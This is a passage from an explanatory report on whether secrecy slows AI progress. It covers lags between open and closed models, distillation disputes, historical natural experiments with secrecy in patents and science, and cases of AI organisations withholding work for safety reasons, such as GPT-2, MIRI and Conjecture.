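| Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 2–3.5 months |
| AISI, cyber only | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
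| Epoch AI, cyber only | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The figures for public and private benchmarks come from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests. Developers can't practise on a private test, so the difference suggests that open models do better on familiar questions than on new ones. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, also suspects that the Artificial Analysis index doesn't accurately represent the true frontier. It expects open models to stay closest in coding, where developers have public code to train on and can check answers automatically.

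*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most careful of these comparisons, though it covers only cybersecurity. The strongest open model tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short security tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a long attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

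AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in this field had narrowed. But AISI gives less weight to the network test, which used only a few simulated networks with no active defenders. It also warns that its results don't predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in cyber skill that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI, its US government counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work at its release, but found it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

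By October, the gap may have widened again. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as well as closed models had 6–7 months earlier. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, which may explain part of the change.

### How withheld advances spread

Knowing that an advance works can help others replicate it. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that helped others build similar models. Epoch AI compares the effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after someone showed it was possible. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months with limited public information.

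A rival still has to pay for experiments. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind GLM) spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could learn enough from the leaders' announcements.

**Using the product.** Customers can see what a model does well and badly, and outsiders can guess its size from its speed and price. According to Cottier, interest in GPT-3 grew most after people began posting examples of its output on Twitter, rather than when the paper came out. A company can limit what outsiders learn by choosing its customers, as Anthropic did when it offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

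**Staff moves.** Anthropic's founders included people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI. A commenter on Cottier's work guessed that they had matched it by mid-2021 without publishing anything. But staff often take their know-how to the richest companies, as those who left DeepMind did. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

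**Leaks and theft.** In March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta began to share them with approved researchers. Leaked weights are easy to recognise once they are public, but a stolen method may leave no trace. Cottier left espionage and leaks by staff out of his study because they didn't seem to have played a part in the spread of GPT-3-like models. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that they are rare, because a thief has no reason to reveal the theft and the victim may not know about it.

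Cottier found little sign of independent discovery among the models that followed GPT-3, because their developers had all read the GPT-3 paper. It probably mattered more with o1. Independent discovery is the only way an advance spreads that a company can't stop with better security, and it sets the upper limit on how long secrecy can work.

### Distillation

Companies openly use distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. American developers object when a rival distils their models.

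DeepSeek's release of R1 provided a good measurement, because DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train several smaller models. Epoch AI collected the scores:

| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
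| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smaller models kept most of R1's skill on MATH, an easier set of problems, but lost much more on the harder tests. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed by a factor of several on GPQA and far more on MATH, both of which cover narrow subjects. For a broad range of abilities, it tentatively guesses that distillation is equivalent to having several times as much compute, but less than ten times.

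Distilled models may also do better on tests than in real work, and they tend to store fewer facts. A developer still has to run its own reinforcement learning to get good reasoning on many kinds of task. Distillation can't put a follower ahead of the leader unless the follower adds something the leader doesn't have.

Several American companies complained about distillation in 2026. In February, OpenAI told Congress that it had found persistent distillation attempts by actors in China and Russia, and accused DeepSeek of free-riding on the work of American developers. iPress' *Модель, яка "лякає"*, a Ukrainian account of a Bloomberg article, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information on how to prevent distillation. By April, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Fast Company Middle East reports Google's complaint that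 somebody had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to extract its abilities.

Some of the numbers in these complaints matter much more than others. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, while about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. The 100,000 prompts to Gemini would have produced only 1 billion tokens even if each answer had been 10,000 tokens long.

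Critics replied that the same American companies had trained their models on the work of writers and artists without permission. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, although the web pages used to train V3 contained some text those models had generated. Both sides have equally strong commercial reasons for their claims about copying, and nobody outside these companies has measured how much of any Chinese model's ability came from distillation.

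Hiding the reasoning text makes distillation harder, but other developers still built reasoning models within months. After DeepSeek released R1, they could also distill from a free model with fully visible reasoning.

### What a lag cannot measure

Secrecy is only one cause of a follower's lag, and another is having less compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but knows all of its methods, and effective compute grows 12× a year for both, as in the opening example, the follower will reach the leader's present level in about 11 months. If distillation makes the follower's compute three times as effective, the lag falls to about six months. Learning every new method six months late would add less than three months to either figure.

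So the lags observed in 2026 could come mostly from the difference in compute, with little contribution from secret methods. Other combinations, such as a smaller compute gap and better-kept secrets, would also fit, so the lag alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Release dates can also distort measured lags. Gopher was a year old when DeepMind announced it, so counting from announcements would have put DeepMind 19 months behind OpenAI instead of seven. Today, release dates may instead understate the lag. If a closed developer uses a model privately for four months before releasing it, and an open developer releases its model as soon as it is ready, a four-month gap between the releases means the open developer is eight months behind.

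A follower that matches a model's scores has not necessarily found the same method. OPT-175B was a deliberate copy of GPT-3, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how closely R1's training resembles o1's. A follower that reached the same score by distillation may be unable to make the next advance alone, whereas one that worked out the method can.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 separates two lags. The first is how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability, and the second is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current ability. Almost all published lags measure the first. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, the first lag was at least five months. Moonshot's models had gained about 6 points on the ECI in the five and a half months before K2.6's release. At that rate, Moonshot would have needed about seven months to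 reach the closed models of April 2026, which were nearly 8 points ahead.

Some policy arguments depend on rivals catching up quickly. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that countries shouldn't give up safety rules for a lead that will disappear within months, citing a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But test scores also converge when both sides get close to the maximum, even if their abilities still differ. The leaders can also use their best models to speed up their own research before anyone else has access to them. Epoch AI thinks this advantage is small so far but could widen the gap within a few years, even if the difference in compute stays the same.

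## Natural experiments outside AI: what secrecy did to invention and science

Companies choose which results to keep secret, so the effect of secrecy can't be measured by comparing published AI methods with unpublished ones. The methods companies most want to hide are probably the best ones, which would have attracted the most follow-up work anyway. In other fields, economists have avoided this problem by using natural experiments, in which a law, a war or a contract changed who could use existing knowledge and left a similar group unaffected.

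### Secrecy orders in the Second World War

In July 1940 the US Congress allowed the patent office to order inventors to keep their inventions secret. An inventor who received an order could not get a patent or tell anyone about the invention, had no right of appeal, and from 1941 risked two years in prison for disobeying. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications. The orders covered radar, cryptography, synthetic rubber and much else. The office lifted nearly all of them on 30 November 1945.

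Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used how often later patents cited the secret ones as a rough measure of follow-up invention. He couldn't simply compare secret patents with public ones, because officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. But the secrecy orders ended together, so an application from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from early 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy discouraged follow-up work, the earlier secret patents should have been cited less than the later ones, relative to public patents from the same field and year.

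Among applicants without contracts from the government's wartime research office, they did:

| Year of application | Extra wait for the patent (all applicants) | Difference in the chance of any later citation (applicants without contracts) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | −6.5 percentage points |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | −3.9 points |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | −1.7 points |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | +2.1 points |
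| 1944 | 0.4 years | +0.4 points |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | +6.4 points |

The last column compares secret patents with patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public. By 1945 the secret ones did better, as expected of more important inventions that secrecy had hardly delayed. The gap shifted by about 13 percentage points between 1940 and 1945. The difference came mostly from patents filed three to four years after the original and faded after that. So secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-up inventions, but later inventors still built on the originals.

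Companies also moved away from the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. In the five years after the war, a company whose applications in a field had all been made secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there than one with hardly any secret applications, after adjusting for their pre-war records. The gap was 67 points for companies with fewer than 20 patents before 1940. For larger companies it was about 22 points, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

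The policy did keep the inventions hidden. Until 1945, new technical words from the titles of secret patents were no more common in books and other patents than other new words were. Their use jumped that year. Almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 product catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont, compared with about 10% of other new terms.

The results are less clear for the whole economy. Gross found no effect on citations among contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers, and none when he combined all applicants. Patents did not have to list citations until 1947, so the earliest follow-up work is missing. The fields with the most secrecy were also growing quickly before and after the war, and Gross had no clean comparison group for them. His study is good evidence that secrecy held back work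 on particular inventions, but it can't show how much secrecy slowed technology overall.

### A law that made patents public sooner

American law changed in the opposite direction in 1999. Until then, the patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The American Inventors Protection Act required applications filed from 29 November 2000 to be published 18 months after filing. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had signed a letter warning that the change would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

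Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, compared 316,563 American applications from 1998–2003 with European applications for the same inventions. The European office had always published applications after 18 months, so the comparison could account for changes in interest in an invention that the American law didn't cause. After the United States adopted the same rule, American patents received 14.7% more citations from other inventors in the ten years after disclosure. The time to their first few citations also fell by 25–29%, partly because other inventors could see the patents sooner.

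Earlier publication seems to have reduced duplicated work. Hegde and colleagues used patent text to measure how much each patent overlapped with later ones. The overlap fell by about 2% among the most similar patents and rose by about 12% among moderately similar ones, as one would expect if inventors dropped projects others had already finished and borrowed more from related work.

The law didn't reduce research spending either. Companies in fields where patents had taken longest to appear gained the most from the change. A company increased its research spending by about 4% for each extra 16 months by which the law sped up publication. This is evidence against the argument that companies need secrecy to make research profitable. But the law also let inventors, once their patents were granted, claim royalties for use of their inventions from the date of publication. A developer that publishes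 a training method usually has no such claim. The spending estimate is also less secure than the citation results because it lacks a European comparison, and the fields with long waits included digital communications, which went through the dot-com boom and bust in the same years.

The main weakness of the twin comparison is that the European office had already published every invention in it. Hegde and colleagues therefore measured the effect of a second publication, in a place where American inventors were more likely to look. They expect a first publication to have a larger effect, and a comparison with Japanese twins supports this. Few Americans could read the Japanese versions, and the wait for a first citation fell by 37%, compared with 20% in the equivalent European comparison.

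Publication also helped inventors sell their ideas. Hegde and Luo found in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* that, after the change, biomedical companies licensed inventions about 10 months sooner. Publication lets buyers inspect an invention, which makes it easier to sell as long as the seller has some protection other than secrecy.

### The break-up of international science after 1914

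The First World War cut scientists off from each other's work. Before the war, the Harvard library received the *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie*, a German chemistry journal, about 26 days after publication. In 1917 the journal took about 500 days to arrive. After the war, scientists from the Allied countries boycotted those from Germany and its wartime partners. They kept Germans out of every international conference in 1919 and about half of those held in 1924 and 1925, and formally ended the boycott only in 1926.

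Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that during the First World War, scientists' citations to recent work from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations to work from their own country. Citations to enemy research from before the war didn't fall in the same way, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to cite it out of patriotism.

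Iaria and colleagues measured the effect on output by comparing scientists who had relied on the best foreign research before the war with those who had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had depended more on foreign work than American biologists had. The estimates imply that the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year after 1914, relative to the biologists. Scientists cut off from the enemy side also produced less work that led to Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

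Losing access to the very best research reduced scientists' output the most. Scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. Scientists with above-average output also lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as the rest, though they had been publishing more to begin with. This supports the worry that embargoes on a few important AI papers do more harm than one would expect from the number of papers withheld.

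The main difficulty with this study is that the war disrupted science in many other ways. Iaria and colleagues controlled for changes that affected all scientists in the same field on the same side. They got similar results when they left out chemists, many of whom worked on weapons, and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died in greater numbers. But the war and the boycott also stopped visits, conferences and much informal contact, so the study can't isolate the effect of losing journals.

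### Human genes under contract

Delaying or restricting access for a short time can have lasting effects. The public Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, set out to read all human genes and put each result online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, started its own effort in 1999 and published a draft in 2001. By then, the public project had not read 1,682 of the genes in Celera's draft, about 6% of all known human genes. Celera kept control of each of these genes until the public project read it in 2002 or 2003.

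Celera restricted how its data could be used but did not keep them secret. Anyone could view the data on its website, and academics could use them free for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for full access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product had to negotiate a licence. Companies paid even though they knew the public project would release the same genes within two years.

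*Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010) found that Celera's genes averaged 1.2 scientific papers each by 2009, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in 2001. About 3% of Celera's genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. But the public project had begun with genes of known medical importance, so Celera's genes may have been less promising from the start.

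Williams therefore followed the same genes over time, and found that research on them increased as soon as Celera's control ended. She also compared the 1,047 genes released from that control in 2002 with the 635 released in 2003. Nothing in earlier publications suggested that the first group was more promising. Research on the second group increased a year later, but by 2009 scientists still knew less about what those genes did than about the first group. The results are consistent with an extra year of restriction causing a permanent loss of one year of research.

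Williams estimated the overall reduction in later research and products at 20–30%. Murray and others had earlier found a similar effect for genetically engineered mice, whose use the chemical company DuPont restricted. When the restrictions ended, citations to papers on those mice rose by 20–40% relative to papers on other mice.

These percentages are for particular genes and mice, and the loss to biology as a whole was probably smaller, because a scientist who avoids a restricted gene can study another one and still add to knowledge. Celera's entry also seems to have sped up the public project, which moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera announced its plans. If the prospect of selling access brought all the genes into public hands two years sooner, that could outweigh the loss on 6% of them.

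### Physicists and fission, 1939–1940

The best-known attempt by scientists to withhold their own results has no comparison group, but its participants left detailed records. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them, a process called fission. If each split released enough neutrons to cause further splits, the resulting chain reaction could release enormous energy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had thought of nuclear chain reactions in 1933 and feared that Germany would build a bomb.

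On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, and suggested that physicists keep results on whether fission releases extra neutrons private. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, thought a bomb unlikely and disliked secrecy. In March, experiments in Paris and New York showed that fission releases extra neutrons. The French group published at once. Szilard and Fermi sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the journal to delay publication.

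Szilard's colleague Victor Weisskopf then cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual but that the journals delay printing them, so nobody would lose credit for a discovery. British physicists were willing to join. Joliot refused in early April, saying the idea was reasonable but too late, because American newspapers had already reported related work. His group was also competing to be first. The Americans released their papers, and on 22 April the French reported that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The figure was too high, but the finding suggested that a chain reaction was possible. Two days later, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth told the German army that a nuclear explosive might be feasible.

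Germany could have started its bomb programme even without that one refusal. Fission was a German discovery, and anyone with a neutron source and some uranium could look for the neutrons it releases. Three groups had found them within weeks of each other. Secrecy would have kept the number released per fission from German physicists only until they measured it themselves, which might have taken months if nobody had thought it urgent.

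Szilard had more success a year later. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite, a cheap form of carbon, absorbed few enough neutrons to be promising. Szilard asked them not to publish. Fermi was angry, but the head of Columbia's physics department, George Pegram, took Szilard's side and Fermi gave way.

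In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a leading German physicist, measured graphite too and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his sample was impure. The German programme chose heavy water instead, whose only large source was a plant in occupied Norway. Saboteurs and bombers attacked the plant from 1943, and Germany never got a reactor to work. Fermi's graphite reactor started in Chicago in December 1942.

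Historians disagree about how much withholding the measurement mattered. The physicist Hans Bethe argued in 2000 that Bothe's mistake led the Germans to give up on graphite. If so, publishing Fermi's figure could have revealed the mistake, and Szilard's request may have been among the most effective acts of secrecy in the history of science. The historian Mark Walker found that another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had told the German army that impurities explained Bothe's result. On this account, officials knew that pure graphite might work but judged it too expensive compared with heavy water. Publication would then have made less difference, though a reliable American figure might have persuaded them to pay for purification.

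Walker's account weakens the case for secrecy but still allows that it helped. Either way, the German army decided in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. The missing figure therefore more plausibly explains why Germany had no reactor than why it had no bomb.

Withholding was also easier to organise in 1940. The war had begun, and most of the physicists outside Germany who could have broken the agreement were on the same side or had stopped publishing. A few journals printed nearly all the important papers. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, set up a committee to which editors sent sensitive work, and authors kept their claim to be first. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper suggesting that uranium could be turned into a new element, now called plutonium, that would be suitable as nuclear fuel. The paper appeared in 1946. AI has no such bottleneck, because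 researchers can put papers or code online without going through an editor.

The lack of published papers was itself a clue that secret work was under way. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, and was disappointed that nobody in the West responded. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched the journals in a university library in Voronezh and found no new papers on fission, even from the leading Western physicists who had previously published on it. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

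Flerov was right, but his letter was probably not decisive. Soviet spies had obtained British plans for a bomb by late 1941, and the government restarted its own research in September 1942. He deduced from the missing papers that a project existed. He couldn't work out the method from them, but knowing that serious people thought a bomb possible was valuable in itself.

### What a written design leaves out

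Some know-how stays private even when nobody tries to hide it. According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi use the term "tacit knowledge" for knowledge that nobody has put into words and that perhaps nobody can.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi used historical records and the recollections of weapons designers to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons. They argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but limited sense, because anyone rebuilding them would have to reinvent part of the technology, even with the old documents.

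The early history gives their argument some support. The American project took about three years from its formal start in August 1942 to its first test. The Soviet Union took four years from August 1945, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Britain took almost six years from its decision in January 1947, although some of its scientists had worked on the American project. If a design were enough, the followers should have been faster. But they also had less money than the Americans, and the Soviet Union was short of uranium, so tacit knowledge can explain only part of the delay.

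An American experiment in the 1960s points the other way. Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb* describes how the weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons to design one from public sources. After about two and a half years, they produced a design that experts considered credible. But they never had to make the parts or test the result, the stages where practical skill matters most. The two findings are compatible if a capable outsider can work out a design on paper but needs much longer to turn it into a working object.

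Training a large AI model involves similar skills, as the logbooks of Meta's engineers show. But the comparison holds only until the model is trained. Someone who copies a bomb's blueprint still has to find the uranium and machine the parts, whereas someone who copies a model's weights can run them on ordinary AI chips with widely available software. Developers could lose the skill of training frontier models if they stopped for a generation, but people could keep using the old ones.

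### Learning by doing in chip-making

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, put numbers on how much of this kind of know-how reaches competitors. They studied makers of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. New chip factories produce many faulty chips at first, and costs fall as engineers find and fix the causes. Irwin and Klenow estimated that each doubling of experience cut the cost of a chip by about 20%. They also found that a company learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more. A simplified version is

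experience = own past output + ⅓ × rivals' past output

Suppose the leading company has made 30 million chips, a smaller one 10 million, and the rest of the industry another 30 million. The leader's effective experience is 30 + 40/3, or about 43 million chips, and the smaller company's is 10 + 60/3, or 30 million. The smaller company's costs are about 12% higher than the leader's. If no know-how reached competitors, the leader would have three times as much experience as the smaller company, whose costs would be about 42% higher.

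So most know-how stayed inside the company that gained it, but enough reached other companies to close much of the gap. A follower's rivals together make far more chips than it does, so even a small share of their experience adds up. Irwin and Klenow found that know-how spread as easily between countries as within them, which suggests it would be difficult to keep in one country. They also found little sign that experience with one generation of chips helped with the next, so an established leader had to relearn much of its craft every few years, which gave newcomers a chance.

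The main weakness is that companies don't publish their costs, so Irwin and Klenow had to infer them from prices and output, using a model of how chipmakers compete. If the model is wrong, some of what looks like learning could be a change in profit margins. AI developers gain experience mainly through experiments and training runs, and nobody has estimated an equivalent of the one-third figure for them.

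### What carries over to AI

In all four natural experiments, inventors and scientists did more follow-up work when they could see and use earlier results than when they couldn't. The episodes range from 1914 to the 2000s and cover several sciences, so it would be surprising if AI were a complete exception. They are evidence that earlier ideas help people produce new ones, an effect that the knowledge production function includes in *φ*.

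The sizes of these effects don't apply to AI as easily. The losses of 20–30% in genetics and about 30% in wartime science come from comparing the research most exposed to a restriction with similar research that was less exposed. Subtracting them from the growth rate of AI would be a mistake, because researchers who can't see a company's latest training method can work on a published one instead, just as the scientists who avoided Celera's genes could study others.

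Research cycles are also much shorter in AI, so even a short delay can cover a lot of research. The 1999 patent law, a move towards openness, still allowed 18 months of secrecy, three times as long as DeepMind's reported six-month embargo. But if an AI project takes four months, that embargo lasts for one and a half projects, while a two-year secret lasts for only two-thirds of a follow-up invention that takes three years. A delay therefore does more harm in a fast field, but it is also harder to maintain because rivals make the same discovery sooner. The replication lags for recent AI models suggest that rivals often need months rather than years to match them.

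The concentration of AI research in large developers probably protects the frontier from some of the harm of secrecy. Gross found that small companies reacted most strongly to secrecy orders, while contractors who could share secrets with selected partners showed no loss of citations. A large AI developer resembles the contractors because it can share a method among its own researchers without telling anyone else. Universities and small companies are more like the inventors the orders cut off. Secrecy in AI may therefore mainly reduce the number of outsiders who can contribute, and slow the leading companies less.

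The wartime studies also involve barriers that AI companies can't match. An American inventor under a secrecy order could be imprisoned for disclosing the invention, and a German scientist in 1917 could not take a job at Harvard. AI researchers change employers often, and in California, where many of them work, the law generally stops companies from barring staff from joining a competitor. Contracts can forbid engineers to take documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed. Withholding the same papers should therefore leave a smaller gap in knowledge between the top AI companies than it would have between the two sides in the First World War.

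Leaks are more damaging in software. A chipmaker that learned a rival's technique still had to adjust its own machines, and Joliot's readers still had to obtain uranium. A developer can use a leaked kernel the same day if it has the chips the kernel was written for. A leaked training method takes longer to benefit from because it still requires a large training run.

Commercial secrecy also usually hides less than Szilard's did. In 1940 the physicists were hiding both a measurement and the project that used it, so Flerov could infer the project only from the lack of publications. An AI company that sells access to a model has already revealed that its project exists and works. The closest modern equivalent to the fission secret is a capable model that a company uses only internally. Competitors might still suspect that such a model exists if several of the company's researchers suddenly stopped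 publishing on the same subject.

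## Withholding for safety: what organisations did and what followed

Szilard asked physicists to keep results private because he feared what others would do with them. Since 2018, several AI organisations have given similar reasons for withholding their work. Some worried about misuse of a particular model, and others worried that their ideas would make AI advance too quickly.

### GPT-2's staged release

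In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several coherent paragraphs on most subjects. OpenAI published a paper on the design but released only the smallest of four versions. It kept back the larger versions, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others online, or send spam in bulk. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and released the rest of the model in stages:

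| Month in 2019 | Largest version released |
|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| August | 774 million |
| November | 1.5 billion |

Each stage gave OpenAI time to look for misuse before it released a more capable version. OpenAI also gave selected research partners early access to the larger versions, and published samples of those versions' output so that others could build software to detect machine-written text.

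OpenAI had acknowledged from the start that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2. The paper described the model's design, and anyone could collect the training text again because it came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, said he had copied the full model and planned to release it. He decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others, and his copy turned out to be weaker than the original. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, researchers at Brown University, released a full-size copy and estimated that training one cost about $50,000. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

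The public therefore had a model of the same size and roughly the same quality about six months after the announcement. The original was released after almost nine months, and withholding it for the last two and a half protected very little.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, respondents rated the credibility of the full model's articles at 6.91 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.72 for the version released in August, so withholding the full model until November had held back little additional persuasive power. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI thought this was not good enough to rely on the detector alone.

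The lack of misuse is hard to interpret. The delay may have helped, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to need one, as many researchers said at the time. OpenAI concluded that coordination between developers was difficult but possible. Leahy's change of mind supports that, but the Brown release shows that one group can end the arrangement for everyone.

OpenAI also worked on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. In 2021 the Partnership made six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*:

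- Researchers should disclose more about their work, including its possible harms, and should make discussion of those harms normal.
- Research managers should review possible harms early in a project and praise staff who identify them.
- Conferences and journals should consider in peer review how well authors have dealt with possible harms, and set up a separate review for risky papers.

None of these specifies which results researchers should hold back. The separate review comes closest, but researchers can avoid it by posting a paper online first.

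### MIRI and Conjecture: secrecy by default

OpenAI withheld one model but published the ideas behind it. MIRI went much further in November 2018, when it announced that most of its research would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release it, usually because the release would improve safety in a specific way. MIRI was trying to understand how minds that pursue goals work, to make very capable AI safe, and it feared that any real insight would also help people build such AI sooner. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, also wanted his researchers to be free to follow ideas without stopping to ask whether they were safe to share.

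Two years later MIRI said that the main line of research behind the policy had largely failed and that the organisation's leaders no longer had enough hope in it to keep it as their focus. Outsiders cannot tell whether secrecy contributed. Critics might have spotted a dead end sooner if the work had been published, but the problem may have been too hard anyway.

MIRI staff were also reluctant to discuss their ideas in private with other safety researchers. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a forum essay against this kind of caution, quotes someone involved in the work who later thought MIRI had been "overly cautious". According to this person, MIRI's leaders had a way of thinking that was useful for making AI both safer and more capable, and the fear was that it would spread to other safety researchers, then to OpenAI, and speed up OpenAI's work. They thought there had been too little evidence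 that this would happen and that MIRI should have shared more. This is one participant's opinion, and a commenter on the essay, who didn't know the secrets, couldn't tell whether MIRI was right to keep them.

Leahy, the student who had held back his copy of GPT-2, later co-founded EleutherAI, which built open models such as GPT-NeoX-20B. In 2022 he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and that July it published a policy on "infohazards", information that could do harm if it spread. Conjecture was mainly concerned about ideas that would speed up AI capabilities. It sorted projects into three levels: secret projects, which only named individuals could know about; private projects, which were limited to a defined group such as the company's staff; and public projects, which anyone could know about.

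Conjecture published its rules, so other organisations could see how it would treat anything they shared with it. The policy also means that employees don't each have to guess what is sensitive, as they do when secrecy is informal. But Conjecture has not published a list of what it held back, so the effect of its policy on the pace of AI is as hard to measure as the effect of MIRI's.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

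Interpretability researchers try to work out which calculations inside a trained model produce its behaviour. If they succeed, developers might be able to detect a model that plans to deceive them. The same understanding might also help developers build better models.

State-space models are one of the best-documented examples of interpretability research informing the design of new models. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a transformer that detect a repeating pattern in the text and predict that it will continue. Later that year, a team that included Tri Dao used a small test of this ability to identify what state-space models lacked, and designed a model called H3 to address it. Gu and Dao then built on H3 to design Mamba, and also used an induction test.

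Interpretability was only one contribution to Mamba, though. The H3 team also used a memory test that didn't come from interpretability, and Mamba would have been impractical without the special GPU program. Even if interpretability deserved a tenth of the credit for the 1.5× to 2× gain that Merrill and colleagues measured in their hybrid model, it would account for a gain of about 4–7%.

The clearest case of safety research that sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it partly as a way to make AI do what people want. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post on unpublished safety work, notes that this technique made chatbots possible. Revenue from the chatbots paid for more capabilities research. The technique also made models follow instructions better, so it is hard to say whether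 publishing it did more harm than good.

Soares has publicly supported interpretability research, but he encourages researchers to keep it private if it could significantly advance the frontier. Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, suggest choosing safer topics where possible and sharing riskier results only with selected people.

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* objects that when individuals decide not to publish, only those who worry about the risks slow down, whereas a law can slow every developer and an agreement between leading companies can slow all of its members. These cautious researchers also become isolated from the engineers who build frontier models and would need to use their methods. The essay adds that nobody can learn to make a general intelligence safe without learning something about how to build one, so researchers who avoid every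 result with a use in capabilities will also avoid the most promising safety research.

A rough calculation supports the claim that a small group barely slows the field by not publishing. Suppose a cautious group produces 1% of the field's algorithmic progress, publishes none of it, and nobody else finds the same results. The field then needs about 369 days to make the algorithmic progress it would otherwise have made in 365. Including growth in compute at the rates in the opening example, the delay is less than two days a year. If the same group does a tenth of all safety research and doesn't publish that either, other safety researchers lose access to a tenth of their field's results.

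The calculation's main weakness is that it treats every result as equally important. Cottier guessed that the field would have needed about six more months to discover GPT-3 or the scaling laws if OpenAI had published neither. A small group could delay the field by months if it withheld a discovery that important, so the argument for withholding depends on how likely the group is to make such a discovery and whether it would recognise it.

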